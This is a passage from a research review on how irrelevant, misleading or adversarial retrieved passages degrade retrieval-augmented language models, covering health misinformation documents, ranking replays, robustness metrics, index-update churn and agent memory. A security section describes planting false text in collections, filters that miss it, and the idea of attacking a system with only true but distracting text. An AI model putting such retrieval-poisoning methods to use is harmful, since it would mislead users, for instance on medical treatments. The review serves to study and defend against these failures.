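The "misleading" label also doesn't separate false posts from irrelevant ones. GPT-4 judged each claim based on each post, and a post counted as misleading if GPT-4's verdict contradicted PolitiFact's, whether or not the post was false. In one case, a post with accurate job figures for 2024 led GPT-4 to a wrong verdict on a claim about the 2000s. That post contains no false statement and gives no evidence about the claim, so it is a distractor in the sense used here. Some of the damage in the last column therefore comes from irrelevant text.

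The losses were smaller when the system searched the whole collection instead. With the five highest-ranked posts, the readers scored 1.1 to 5.9 points lower than with no posts, even though at least one of the five was misleading for 44.8% of the claims.

### Health questions

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which a wrong answer could injure someone. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, each with web documents that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They added adversarial documents, which a language model had written to spread misinformation. The table gives the share of answers that were correct about whether a treatment works, with neutrally worded questions and one document at a time. The last column covers the most damaging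 kind of adversarial document.

| Reader and topic | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, COVID-19** | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| **GPT-5, COVID-19** | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| **GPT-4.1, other treatments** | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| **GPT-5, other treatments** | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

On questions about treatments for conditions other than COVID-19, a single well-written false document overturned nearly every right answer. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more thoroughly against misinformation about the pandemic. The figures for models given no documents are rough because each is based on only 22 or 27 answers.

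A helpful document only partly protected against a damaging one. In this test, where the wording of the question already favored the right answer, GPT-4.1 took the correct position in 1.7% of cases with the most damaging kind of document alone, and in 39% to 45% when it also received a helpful one. Correct evidence seems to protect better against irrelevant text. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, adding a passage that supported GPT-3.5 Turbo's original answer removed most of the effect of a related but irrelevant one. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

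The health study didn't test irrelevant documents, although the collections it drew on include documents judged neutral. It therefore can't show how irrelevant documents compare with harmful ones. It also uses a single score, so a reader that gives no answer on whether a treatment works gets the same mark as one that recommends an ineffective treatment, though the consequences are very different.

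### What filters can catch

Research on the security of these systems mostly concerns false text that someone has planted in a collection. Pan, Kan and colleagues proposed checking retrieved passages for false statements, then discarding the passages that contain them or giving those passages less weight. If the check works, it prevents adoption. It does not prevent unsupported changes, because the passages that cause them may be entirely true. It also does not prevent the kind of abstention that true but off-topic passages caused in Llama 3.1 8B.

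A relevance filter should remove passages on other topics, but it may keep false passages because they can look highly relevant. When Amirshahi and colleagues used a ranking model to select the ten best passages from their whole collection, more than 90% of the selected passages came from adversarial documents. Given these passages, GPT-4.1 took the correct position on only 13% of the neutrally worded questions about treatments for conditions other than COVID-19.

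True passages that are related but uninformative could pass both filters, which makes them a security concern as well as a source of accidental errors. An attacker probably needs supporting text to make a system give a particular false answer, but may not need any false statements just to make it unreliable. None of these experiments tests an attack that uses only true text, so how well one would work is unknown.

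An operator also cannot tell from a rise in refusals alone whether the system is under attack or its searches are failing. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that refusals became more common as the number of corrupted passages grew, but that harmless off-topic passages produced the highest refusal rate. Unsupported changes are even harder to notice, because the answer looks ordinary and the passages behind it contain nothing false. Finding them requires comparing the answer with the one the reader gives without those passages.

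## Replays of real retrieval, with and without the extra text

Experiments with chosen distractors show that some kinds of text make answers worse, but not how often a real search returns such text. To find out, researchers give a reader model the text a retriever finds, vary how much of it they include, and record when the answers change. The results are closer to what users would experience but harder to interpret, because the retrieved text mixes helpful, useless and misleading passages that nobody has labelled beforehand.

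### Adding ranked passages one at a time

After their pilot with random and word-matching passages, Oh and Thorne replayed real searches for questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Three retrievers each supplied their 100 highest-ranked 100-word Wikipedia passages. DPR and Contriever compare questions and passages as vectors, while SEAL generates phrases that occur in the collection and uses them to find passages. FiD, the reader from the pilot, answered from the top passage alone, then from the top two, and so on up to 100. Passage order doesn't affect FiD's answer, so each step differs from the last only by the added passage.

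Each question yields a row of ones (right) and zeros (wrong). Here are invented rows for three questions and five passages:

| Question | Result after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 passages | Right with all five | Right at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 1 1 0 0 | No | Yes |
| **B** | 1 1 0 1 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **C** | 0 0 0 0 0 | No | No |

For question A, the second passage produced a correction and the fourth triggered a corruption. With all five passages, the reader answers one of the three questions correctly, so EM is 33%. It answers two of the three correctly at some step, which gives 67%. Question A accounts for the whole difference, because although the third passage also triggered a corruption on question B, the fourth restored the correct answer.

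In real rows, the answer can change several times as passages are added. One question asked which clubs would be relegated from the Premier League, England's top football division, in 2016–17. FiD first answered correctly after six passages, went wrong at the seventh, was right again at the tenth, switched to Norwich City at the sixteenth and returned to the right answer at the seventeenth. The sixteenth passage doesn't mention Norwich, but an earlier one mentions it as a club that had left the league the year before. A passage can therefore trigger an error without being the source of the wrong answer.

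The table shows EM on the development questions. For the last column, Oh and Thorne removed the passages where a right answer turned wrong and the following ones where it stayed wrong.

| Dataset and retriever | All 100 passages | Right at any step | Those passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions, DPR** | 52.5 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| **Natural Questions, SEAL** | 50.0 | 59.4 | 52.9 |
| **Natural Questions, Contriever** | 50.7 | 60.8 | 53.0 |
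| **TriviaQA, DPR** | 72.3 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| **TriviaQA, SEAL** | 67.1 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| **TriviaQA, Contriever** | 69.7 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

On Natural Questions, FiD's final answer was wrong for about 16% of the questions it had answered correctly at an earlier step. On TriviaQA, the share was about 7%.

Oh and Thorne conclude that accuracy on Natural Questions could be at least nine points higher if a system removed the damaging passages. "At least" seems too strong, because the "right at any step" score is an upper bound. Computing it requires the reference answer, which determines where to stop. The score also counts the best of up to 100 attempts at each question, so a reader that switched between two answers would get credit if either was right, even by luck.

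The last column supports this caution. It too relies on the reference answers, yet with SEAL and Contriever on Natural Questions, removing the passages recovered less than a third of the gap. It recovered nearly all of it with DPR, probably because FiD had trained on DPR's search results. (On TriviaQA with SEAL, removal slightly beat the ceiling, which limits only the choice of where to stop and not the choice of passages.)

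### What happened when answers became wrong

Among the first 20 passages, Oh and Thorne found a triggering passage for 1,091 of 8,757 questions, or about 12%. They then read 100 of these cases:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The new answer was right but worded differently | 34 |
| The new answer was an acceptable alternative | 13 |
| The right answer depended on the date | 4 |
| The new answer was wrong and stood in the triggering passage | 43 |
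| The new answer was wrong and stood only in an earlier passage | 4 |
| The new answer was wrong and stood in no passage | 2 |

So the reference answers or the scoring were at fault in 51 of the 100 cases. In one case, FiD changed the date a King Kong ride burned down from "2008" to "June 1, 2008", and EM counted the more precise answer as an error. If the sample is typical, real corruptions affected about 6% of the questions within the first 20 passages, rather than 12%.

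In 43 of the 49 real corruptions, the wrong answer appeared in the new passage. When asked for the real name of Gwen Stacy in *The Amazing Spider-Man*, FiD switched to Mary Jane Watson after it was given a passage about a version of the story in which Watson is an actress who plays Stacy. The passage concerns a different fictional world, but it connects a performer's name with the role. This pattern fits the experiments in which the most distracting passages contained a plausible answer. However, a name can appear in a passage for many reasons, so the count doesn't show that all 43 passages supported the wrong answers.

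Oh and Thorne also checked whether the gap between the two scores remained under more lenient marking. They had two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, judge whether answers to 1,752 questions meant the same as the reference answers. The gap was still about nine points with either judge, which is surprising if half of the apparent corruptions are artefacts. One possible reason is that the "right at any step" score gives a lenient judge many different answers to accept, so mistaken approvals raise it more than they raise the final-answer score. The two judges did differ widely, with FiD scoring 77.6% on all 100 passages according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60.9% according to Claude 2.

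### Attempts to recognise the harmful passages

A filter would be useful if it could recognise triggering passages without knowing the answer. Oh and Thorne first tried attention scores, which measure how much weight the reader gives to each part of its input. Passages that had produced a correction tended to get more attention than triggering ones, but their scores overlapped heavily. Keeping only passages above a minimum score made FiD worse. With the top 20 passages, EM fell from 50.2 without a filter to 49.5 with the loosest cut-off and 46.6 with the strictest.

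Attention was also a poor guide to the source of a wrong answer. In the 1,091 cases with a triggering passage, that passage contained the new answer 68% of the time but received the most attention only 26% of the time. A passage that had earlier produced a correction contained the new answer in 14% of cases but received the most attention in 41%.

They next trained three classifiers to tell triggering passages from those that had produced corrections, based on the question and the passage's title and text. The classifiers were right 74% to 76% of the time. Labelling every passage as helpful would have been right 77% of the time, because 1,308 of the 1,704 test passages had produced corrections, and one classifier labelled almost every passage that way. When the researchers added the passages that had not changed the result and used five categories instead of two, none of the classifiers identified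 a single triggering passage.

Oh and Thorne suspect that highly ranked passages all look relevant, which gives a classifier little basis for telling them apart. The task may also be partly impossible in this form, because whether a passage triggers a corruption depends on the reader and on the passages it already has, and the classifiers had access to neither. For example, the sixteenth passage in the Premier League example might have been harmless if it had ranked fifth.

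### Three measures of robustness

FiD's replay starts with one passage, so it can't show whether retrieval spoiled an answer that the model would have gotten right without it. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also tested models closed-book, meaning without any documents. The study took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, a set whose questions call for several pieces of information. Eleven language models answered them closed-book and with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 Wikipedia documents. The documents came from two retrievers and appeared in ranked, reversed or shuffled order.

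Let f(q, k, o) be a model's score on question q with k documents in order o, and let f(q, 0) be its closed-book score. Cao and colleagues define three measures:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations of question, size and order for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0).
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of combinations for which the score is at least as high as with every smaller number of documents. It leaves out the closed-book answer, and the smallest size has nothing to compare with.
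- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that one set of documents gets in the different orders.

Suppose that a model answers one question as follows, with the documents in ranked order:

| Documents | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

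The closed-book answer was right, and four of the six answers with documents were also right, so the no-degradation rate is 67%. For size robustness, the answers with 10 and 75 documents fail because a smaller set did better. The other three larger sets pass, which gives 60%. For order robustness, suppose the answer with ten documents is right in two orders and wrong in the third. The standard deviation is then 0.47 and the score is about 0.06. If all three answers were right, or all three wrong, the score would be 1.

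Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as those two but less robust. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more robust overall but less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. Cao and colleagues consider these scores surprisingly high, given how easily models fail on specially written distractors. They conclude that developers needn't worry much about whether to use retrieval, how many documents to supply or in what order.

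That conclusion understates the risk to right answers. A no-degradation rate of 90% means that retrieval lowered the score in one of every ten combinations, but this is a share of all questions, including those the model would have got wrong without retrieval. If the model knows 60% of the answers, retrieval has damaged about one in six of those. Experiments with chosen distractors usually report losses as a share of right answers, so some of the difference between their results and this one comes from the denominator.

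The denominator also complicates comparisons between models. A model that was wrong every time would score 100% on all three measures. Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a large one answers 70, and retrieved text makes one in five of the small model's right answers wrong and one in seven of the large model's. The small model loses 8 answers and the large one 10, so the large model has the lower no-degradation rate (90% against 92%) even though it loses a smaller share of its right answers. Cao and colleagues similarly attribute the lower robustness of larger models to their having more right answers to lose.

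These losses can outweigh the benefits of retrieval. Mistral Large was more accurate than o3-mini without documents, but retrieval lowered its score on about 14% of questions and reduced its overall accuracy. If retrieval had never lowered its score on a question, it would have stayed ahead of o3-mini.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of documents, but the models kept losing some right answers while gaining others. When Cao and colleagues chose the best answer from the current and all smaller document sets, accuracy rose much faster than it did in practice. Like the "right at any step" score, this is an upper bound, because the best answer can be chosen only after the answers have been scored.

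Each set-up ran once, and Llama 3.3 70B marked the answers. Its marks agreed with GPT-4o's in 93% of a sample of 2,000. Some apparent losses may therefore be marking errors, particularly where a model gave the same answer in different words.

### Better retrievers and more distracting passages

A stronger retriever should find more gold passages, but it may also find more passages that merely look like answers. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about little-known subjects. They compared BM25 with BGE, which matches vectors, and tried each with and without a reranker. Like Amiraz and colleagues, they called a passage without the answer a hard distractor if its distracting effect, measured here on Qwen 2.5 7B, was above 0.8.

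| Retriever | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 5 | In the top 10 | Accuracy with the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BM25** | 37.1% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| **BM25 with reranker** | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| **BGE** | 49.8% | 62.8% | 68.0% |
| **BGE with reranker** | 52.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

Better retrievers brought in more hard distractors. With BGE and the reranker, the top ten results contained at least one hard distractor for 76% of questions from Natural Questions and PopQA, and for 45% of those from TriviaQA.

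Cuconasu and colleagues measured how often a retriever's results include a passage that could mislead the model if it were the only one supplied. They conclude that retrievers supply passages that degrade accuracy on more than 60% of questions, but this doesn't follow, because the model usually receives other passages too. The retriever that returned the most hard distractors also gave the highest accuracy, so its additional gold passages evidently helped more than its additional distractors hurt.

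Position can affect how much harm a distractor does. Models tend to use text near the beginning or end of their input more than text in the middle. To test this, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen one relevant passage and four weak distractors, and varied the relevant passage's position. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the passage came second to 82.7% when it came last, right before the question. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and on average the loss was slightly greater when the hard distractor came last than when it came third.

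One of their questions was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The reference answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City, and the second of five passages contained it. Qwen answered 1996 when the last passage was about the Summer Games, but 2002 when the researchers moved that passage to third place.

Putting the highest-ranked passages where the model makes best use of them hardly helped with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues tried four systematic orders, including two designed around each model's best positions, and in nearly every comparison these did no better than a random order. With five passages from BGE and the reranker, for example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3% to 75.5% in every order. The researchers suggest that relevant passages and hard distractors both rank highly, so an order that favours the relevant passages also favours the distractors.

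Order can still have a large effect on individual questions. Cao and colleagues found similar average accuracy for all three of their orders, but much higher accuracy when they picked the best order for each question afterwards. The best order varied by question, and a system has no way of knowing which one to use.

### When the model already knows the answer

When a model can already answer a question correctly, retrieved text adds little and can still distract it. Alex Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, made this point in 2023 by comparing facts of different popularity. Without retrieval, models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately, so retrieval helps most with obscure ones.

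Results from Cuconasu and colleagues fit this pattern. The table compares closed-book accuracy with accuracy after reading five passages retrieved with BGE and the reranker, in ranked order. The last two columns are averages over the three datasets.

| Reader | Natural Questions, closed-book | TriviaQA, closed-book | PopQA, closed-book | Average, closed-book | Average, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
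| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 44.2% | 68.8% | 20.4% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 58.6% | 68.0% | 20.6% | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 67.4% | 80.8% | 30.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 74.6% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% |

The average gain shrinks from 24 points for Qwen to 2 for the largest Llama. That model answered only half of the PopQA questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval probably helped it there. If so, its accuracy on the other two datasets can have risen only slightly and may have fallen. The comparison is approximate because the closed-book figures may come from a different sample of questions.

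Popularity only approximates what a model knows. A more direct method is to ask each question without retrieved text, then see how retrieval changes the right and wrong answers. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues did this in *URAG* (2026) with Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions about medical claims. Two of the retrieval methods they compared, RAPTOR and REPLUG, kept more of the right answers but corrected fewer of the wrong ones. RAPTOR searches a tree of summaries at several levels of detail, and REPLUG has the model read each document separately before combining its predictions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that with these methods the model relies more on its own knowledge and less on the retrieved text.

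Some answers that are right without retrieval are lucky guesses, though, so a model that gets them wrong after reading a document hasn't abandoned something it had learned. The medical questions had three options, and the model got 45% of them right. If it chose evenly among the options whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it had learned only about 18% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses.

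Nguyen and colleagues also tested added noise directly. For three tasks, they supplemented the ten retrieved documents with ten irrelevant ones:

| Task | No retrieval | Simple retrieval | Effect of the irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completing Python code** | 88% | 86% | Little change |
| **Checking claims made in conversation** | 47% | 72% | Lower accuracy with most methods |
| **Matching a description to a code change** | 21% | 76% | Lower accuracy with most methods |

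They conclude that strong prior knowledge protects a model from irrelevant text, but a simpler explanation also fits the result. On the coding task, retrieval hadn't helped even without the irrelevant text, so there was no gain to lose. On the other two tasks, the irrelevant documents may have made the useful ones harder to find without disturbing anything the model remembered. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

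In another test, the system searched a medical collection for all questions, so every document was irrelevant. The instructions also showed the model its own confidence in each option. Simple retrieval left accuracy on the coding task at 87% but lowered it on the conversation task from 43% to 34%, a loss of 18 questions out of 200. Of the two tasks, only the conversation task offers "not enough information" as an answer, which matters because a model given only medical documents has good reason to choose it.

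### When no retrieved passage is relevant

A real search sometimes finds nothing useful, and the best response may be to say so. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, built the NoMIRACL dataset to test whether models can recognise when this happens. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions after reading short extracts from Wikipedia, and annotators judged the relevance of up to ten retrieved passages per question. The dataset separates questions with no relevant passages from those with at least one. In the first group, for example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for returned passages about calculators and AC voltage controllers, but none explained the button.

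The models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". Thakur and colleagues report how often each model claimed an answer was present when no passage was relevant, and how often it missed an answer that was there, because a model could avoid one of these errors entirely by always giving the same reply. Llama 2, Orca 2 and Aya-101 made the first error more than 88% of the time. Mistral and Llama 3 models made it less often, but one of them missed the answer in up to 74.9% of cases with a relevant passage. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two errors.

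All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. We also can't count corruptions from this test, because the models never answered the questions. A model might wrongly say that the calculator passages contain the answer and still reply "all clear" from memory. But a system that is supposed to fall back on its own knowledge when a search fails must first notice the failure, and most of these models were bad at that.

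### Errors with all the evidence at hand

A wrong answer after a search can have causes other than the retriever or a distractor. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, September 2026) examines questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its system shows a model the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and lets it read up to six. In a separate step, the model answers using only the question and the collected text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini each answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

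Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not exactly match the reference. In 1,510 of those cases (55%), the model's input included every paragraph that the dataset's annotators had labelled as necessary. This share ranged from 32% for GPT-4.1 Mini on MuSiQue to 92% for Haiku 4.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of these answers were right but worded differently from the reference.

Other errors were failures of reasoning. One question asks who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. The paragraphs name his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister Mary. GPT-4.1 Mini, using an older method that retries after a wrong answer, was given both facts in each of five attempts and answered with the mother every time. Irrelevant text may have contributed to some of these errors, but its presence alone wouldn't show that it did.

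Missing evidence didn't explain all of the remaining errors either. Diehl and Lim supplied the missing paragraphs for the other 1,248 questions and asked again. This produced 335 exact matches (27%), compared with 17 when they asked again with the original text.

Another comparison, which comes close to a test of extra text, kept the same final instructions but gave the model every paragraph, including the distractors. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, reading everything lowered F1 by 5.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and 6.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with reading only the selected paragraphs. On HotpotQA, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 by 3.1 points. The other three differences were too small to be conclusive. How well the models had selected paragraphs probably explains much of this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA they had found 94% to 98% of the necessary paragraphs, so the rest were mostly distractors. On HotpotQA they had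 found only 78% to 84%, so reading everything also supplied missing evidence.

In a final test, the models could ask for up to two more paragraphs before answering again. By exact match, this corrected 211 wrong answers and made 83 right answers wrong. Those 83 were 2.6% of all the answers that had been right, but 6.6% of the 1,260 right answers for which the models had asked for more text. Just over half of all requests came when the models had already read every necessary paragraph, so a lot of the extra reading put right answers at risk for little benefit.

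Both were small, inexpensive models from 2025. Stronger models may reason better from the same text, as Opus 5.5 did in the ContextFact study.

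## Changed answers after index updates, in agent memory and among human readers

A replay of real retrieval usually records one answer before the text changes and one after. If the answer flips, the change may not be the cause, because a language model can answer the same question differently even when its input stays the same. Suppose a model answers correctly in 70% of calls, whatever text it receives. From one call to the next, it has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of going from right to wrong, and the same chance of going from wrong to right. Someone who asked 100 such questions once before and once after an update would expect 42 flips even if the update had no effect.

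Developers can reduce this variation, but not eliminate it, by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. One source is the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a model's probabilities for the next token vary with the type of chip and the number of requests processed together. Short answers vary less because they contain fewer tokens.

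### An audit that asks each question twice

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, allowed for this variation when they studied how answers change as a searchable collection grows. Their index of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, had seven parts, or shards. The system searched only one shard at first and all seven later. Each time, it retrieved eight documents per question and passed up to 1,200 characters of each to DeepSeek V4 Flash. The instructions let the model use its own knowledge, warned that the documents might be irrelevant, and allowed "UNKNOWN" as an answer.

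Ning and Li asked each question twice in each state, with identical documents both times. Let L₁ and L₂ be the two answers with one shard, and H₁ and H₂ the two answers with seven. The function k is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For each question:

same-state agreement = ½ × [k(L₁, L₂) + k(H₁, H₂)]

cross-state agreement = ¼ × [k(L₁, H₁) + k(L₁, H₂) + k(L₂, H₁) + k(L₂, H₂)]

Excess churn is the average, over all questions, of same-state agreement minus cross-state agreement. Three invented cases show how it works:

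| Answers with one shard | Answers with seven shards | Same-state agreement | Cross-state agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris | Lyon, Lyon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris, Paris | Paris, Lyon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Paris, Lyon | Paris, Lyon | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A question can get a negative value by chance, as in the last row. If the update has no effect, negative and positive values should cancel out over many questions.

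Ning and Li used a language model to judge whether two answers agreed in meaning, without showing it the reference answer or the state each answer came from. On 400 items from Natural Questions, answers from different states disagreed 21.125% of the time, while answers from the same state disagreed 10.875% of the time. The excess churn was therefore 10.25 percentage points. Comparing one run before the update with one run after it would have overstated the update's effect by a factor of about two.

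The correction matters even more when answers must be worded identically to count as agreeing. By that standard, answers disagreed 81.2% of the time across states and 74.8% of the time within them, a difference of 6.4 points.

### Stable changes behind a steady score

Ning and Li also looked for stable changes, where the two answers in each state agreed with each other but disagreed with both answers in the other. They repeated the audit on TriviaQA, and again on 100 of the 400 Natural Questions items with a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

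| | Natural Questions, V4 Flash | TriviaQA, V4 Flash | Natural Questions, V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| **Excess churn in meaning** | 10.25 points | 2.1 points | 8.75 points |
| **95% interval** | 7.2 to 13.4 | 0.1 to 4.5 | 4.0 to 14.3 |
| **Change in EM** | −1.50 points | +1.25 points | +3.00 points |
| **Stable changes of meaning** | 40 | 5 | 6 |

EM changed little and in no consistent direction, but in all three tests the answers changed more than ordinary variation explains. The effect on TriviaQA was small, and its interval almost reaches zero. On Natural Questions, the 40 stable changes account for 10 of the 10.25 points, so the update consistently changed a minority of answers and had little effect on most of the others.

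One of the 40 was harmful. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, a type of spaceship in *Star Wars*, the model answered *The Devastator* twice with one shard, which matched the reference. With seven shards, it twice answered *The Executor*, a different ship. Another was a repair. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the model answered "UNKNOWN" twice with one shard and correctly named Polly Walker twice with seven.

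In 35 of the 40 stable changes, none of the four answers matched the reference exactly, so EM could not register the change. Some of these were probably moves from one wrong answer to another. Others may have involved a right answer in a long sentence, which EM marks as wrong, or a question with several defensible answers. For example, one question asked for the top three horses in the Grand National, a British horse race, without giving a year, and the model switched from the 2013 result to the 2019 one. The published scores are therefore not enough to sort the 40 changes into corrections and corruptions.

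Chance could also produce some stable changes, because there were only two calls per state. A model that picks between two answers at random, with equal odds each time, will show a stable change on an eighth of its questions on average. Given how often answers within the same state disagreed on Natural Questions, chance should account for at most about 11 of the 40.

The audit doesn't establish that irrelevant text caused the rest, because nobody labelled the documents as useful or irrelevant, or tested which of them changed an answer. On Natural Questions, the expansion replaced most of what the model read, since the two sets of eight documents shared only 1.19 documents on average.

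Ning and Li also ran the system with three shards and with no retrieval. Six of the Natural Questions answers made a stable change between one shard and three, then changed back with all seven. Going from no retrieval to one shard produced 33 stable changes, nearly as many as the later expansion. EM was highest with no retrieval, at 17.6% on Natural Questions compared with 15.1% for seven shards. The collection was therefore a poor match for these questions, and a better one might give different results.

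Another limit is that the shards were always added in the same order, so the effect of a larger collection can't be separated from the effect of those particular pages. Both models come from one developer, and the V4 Pro test changed the software interface along with the model. A model from the same family judged which answers agreed, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict on 95.7% of the pairs in a sample of 50 questions. The amount of churn could easily differ in another system, but anyone who updates a collection can use the same method of asking each question twice before and after.

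### Lessons and notes that agents keep

Many assistants and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) also retrieve text they wrote themselves, such as stored lessons from earlier tasks or notes on past conversations. They can retrieve a faulty or irrelevant note whenever a new request resembles it.

Repeated runs are just as necessary here. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tasks such as simulated household chores, science experiments and customer service. They ran each task three times without memory and treated the majority result as the agent's normal one. In three further runs without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. It failed 6.5% of them when given lessons from earlier tasks, and 4.5% with WikiTrace, which also lets it open the record behind each lesson.

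In the extra runs, the agent tried again without the lessons and failed more often, so the 6.5% failure rate with the lessons is not evidence that they did harm. Older memory methods had failure rates about equal to the rerun rate or higher.

Stored lessons still caused some failures. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures across five memory methods, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three original runs. A language model traced 184 of them (52%) to a lesson the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 of these cases. In another 41, it was valid but didn't apply to the task, which is the closest equivalent to irrelevant text. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory. These labels are based on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure.

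### Irrelevant memories in conversations

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines memories that are on topic but of the wrong kind. In its example, a user with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen. The system has stored a story about a friend who took ibuprofen and felt better, general advice to suggest common painkillers for headaches, and a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. A similarity search may return the first two but rank the warning too low to include. The friend's story is true, but it doesn't show whether ibuprofen is safe for this user.

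Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label where the error began in 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems on LoCoMo, the conversation dataset used in the ContextFact study. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of errors arose at retrieval. In 55.6% of these factual errors, memories of an unsuitable kind had overshadowed the right evidence. When the conversation contained no answer and the system should have declined to give one, 97.7% of errors arose when the system wrote its notes.

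Much of the 97.7% is due to the labelling procedure. The labelling model first checked whether the wrong answer could have come from any stored memory, even a loosely related one, and if so it recorded a writing error. Because every retrieved memory is also a stored one, the model would usually record a writing error even when the system had retrieved an accurate but uninformative note and inferred too much from it.

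MemGuard, their proposed system, keeps facts, events and routines in separate stores. For each question, a language model estimates how useful each store will be and divides a limit of 20 memories among them accordingly. The system then follows recorded links between memories to bring in related ones from other stores, such as the asthma warning.

The results are mixed:

- **Accuracy of the notes.** On HaluMem, a test of errors in memory systems, 89.5% of the memories MemGuard stored were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system.
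- **Final answers.** On the same test, MemGuard answered 59.5% of questions correctly, while an earlier system called MemOS answered 67.2%. MemGuard ran on a weaker language model than its rivals, which may explain part of the gap.
- **Questions without an answer.** On LoCoMo, MemGuard handled 89.5% of these correctly. A-Mem, the only other system with a published score in that comparison, managed 68.8%.
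- **Overall accuracy on LoCoMo.** MemGuard scored 75.5% and MemOS 75.8%. The tie flatters MemGuard, because its average includes the unanswerable questions, on which it did especially well, and the MemOS average leaves them out.

Cleaner notes helped the system decline to answer when it should, but didn't give it the best final answers. When MemGuard retrieved more memories, its average accuracy on LoCoMo rose, but it got worse at declining unanswerable questions. Park and Lee saw a similar effect with extra Wikipedia passages.

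Separating memories also has drawbacks. On PerLTQA, another set of questions about personal histories, accuracy fell from 76.3% with one shared store to 69.7% when Ha and colleagues split the store by type. Choosing the right stores for each question raised it to 74.2%, and adding the links raised it to 79.4%. MemGuard also took 17.8 seconds to store ten memories, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

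Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) place less blame on retrieval. In *MemTrace*, they tested 13 configurations of memory systems and found that when the systems failed, the evidence had been retrievable ten times as often as it had been missing. The two groups probably disagree partly because they label errors differently. If the right memory reaches the model but an irrelevant one distracts it, Ha and colleagues call that a retrieval error, while Long and colleagues would presumably call it a failure to use the evidence.

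*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) supports the second description. In its harder tasks, the retrieved memories included the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In tests with deliberately added bad memories, distractors had small effects that were not statistically significant, while outdated memories significantly harmed one of the tested systems. The pilot was too small to show that distractors are harmless, but outdated facts may be the more serious problem for systems that store text over long periods.

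### People judging answers with unhelpful background

Irrelevant text can also affect the person who checks the answer. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, asked 95 people to judge a system's answers to questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Everyone saw the paragraph from which the system had taken its answer. What they saw beside it depended on their group:

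- no background
- the second paragraph needed to check the answer
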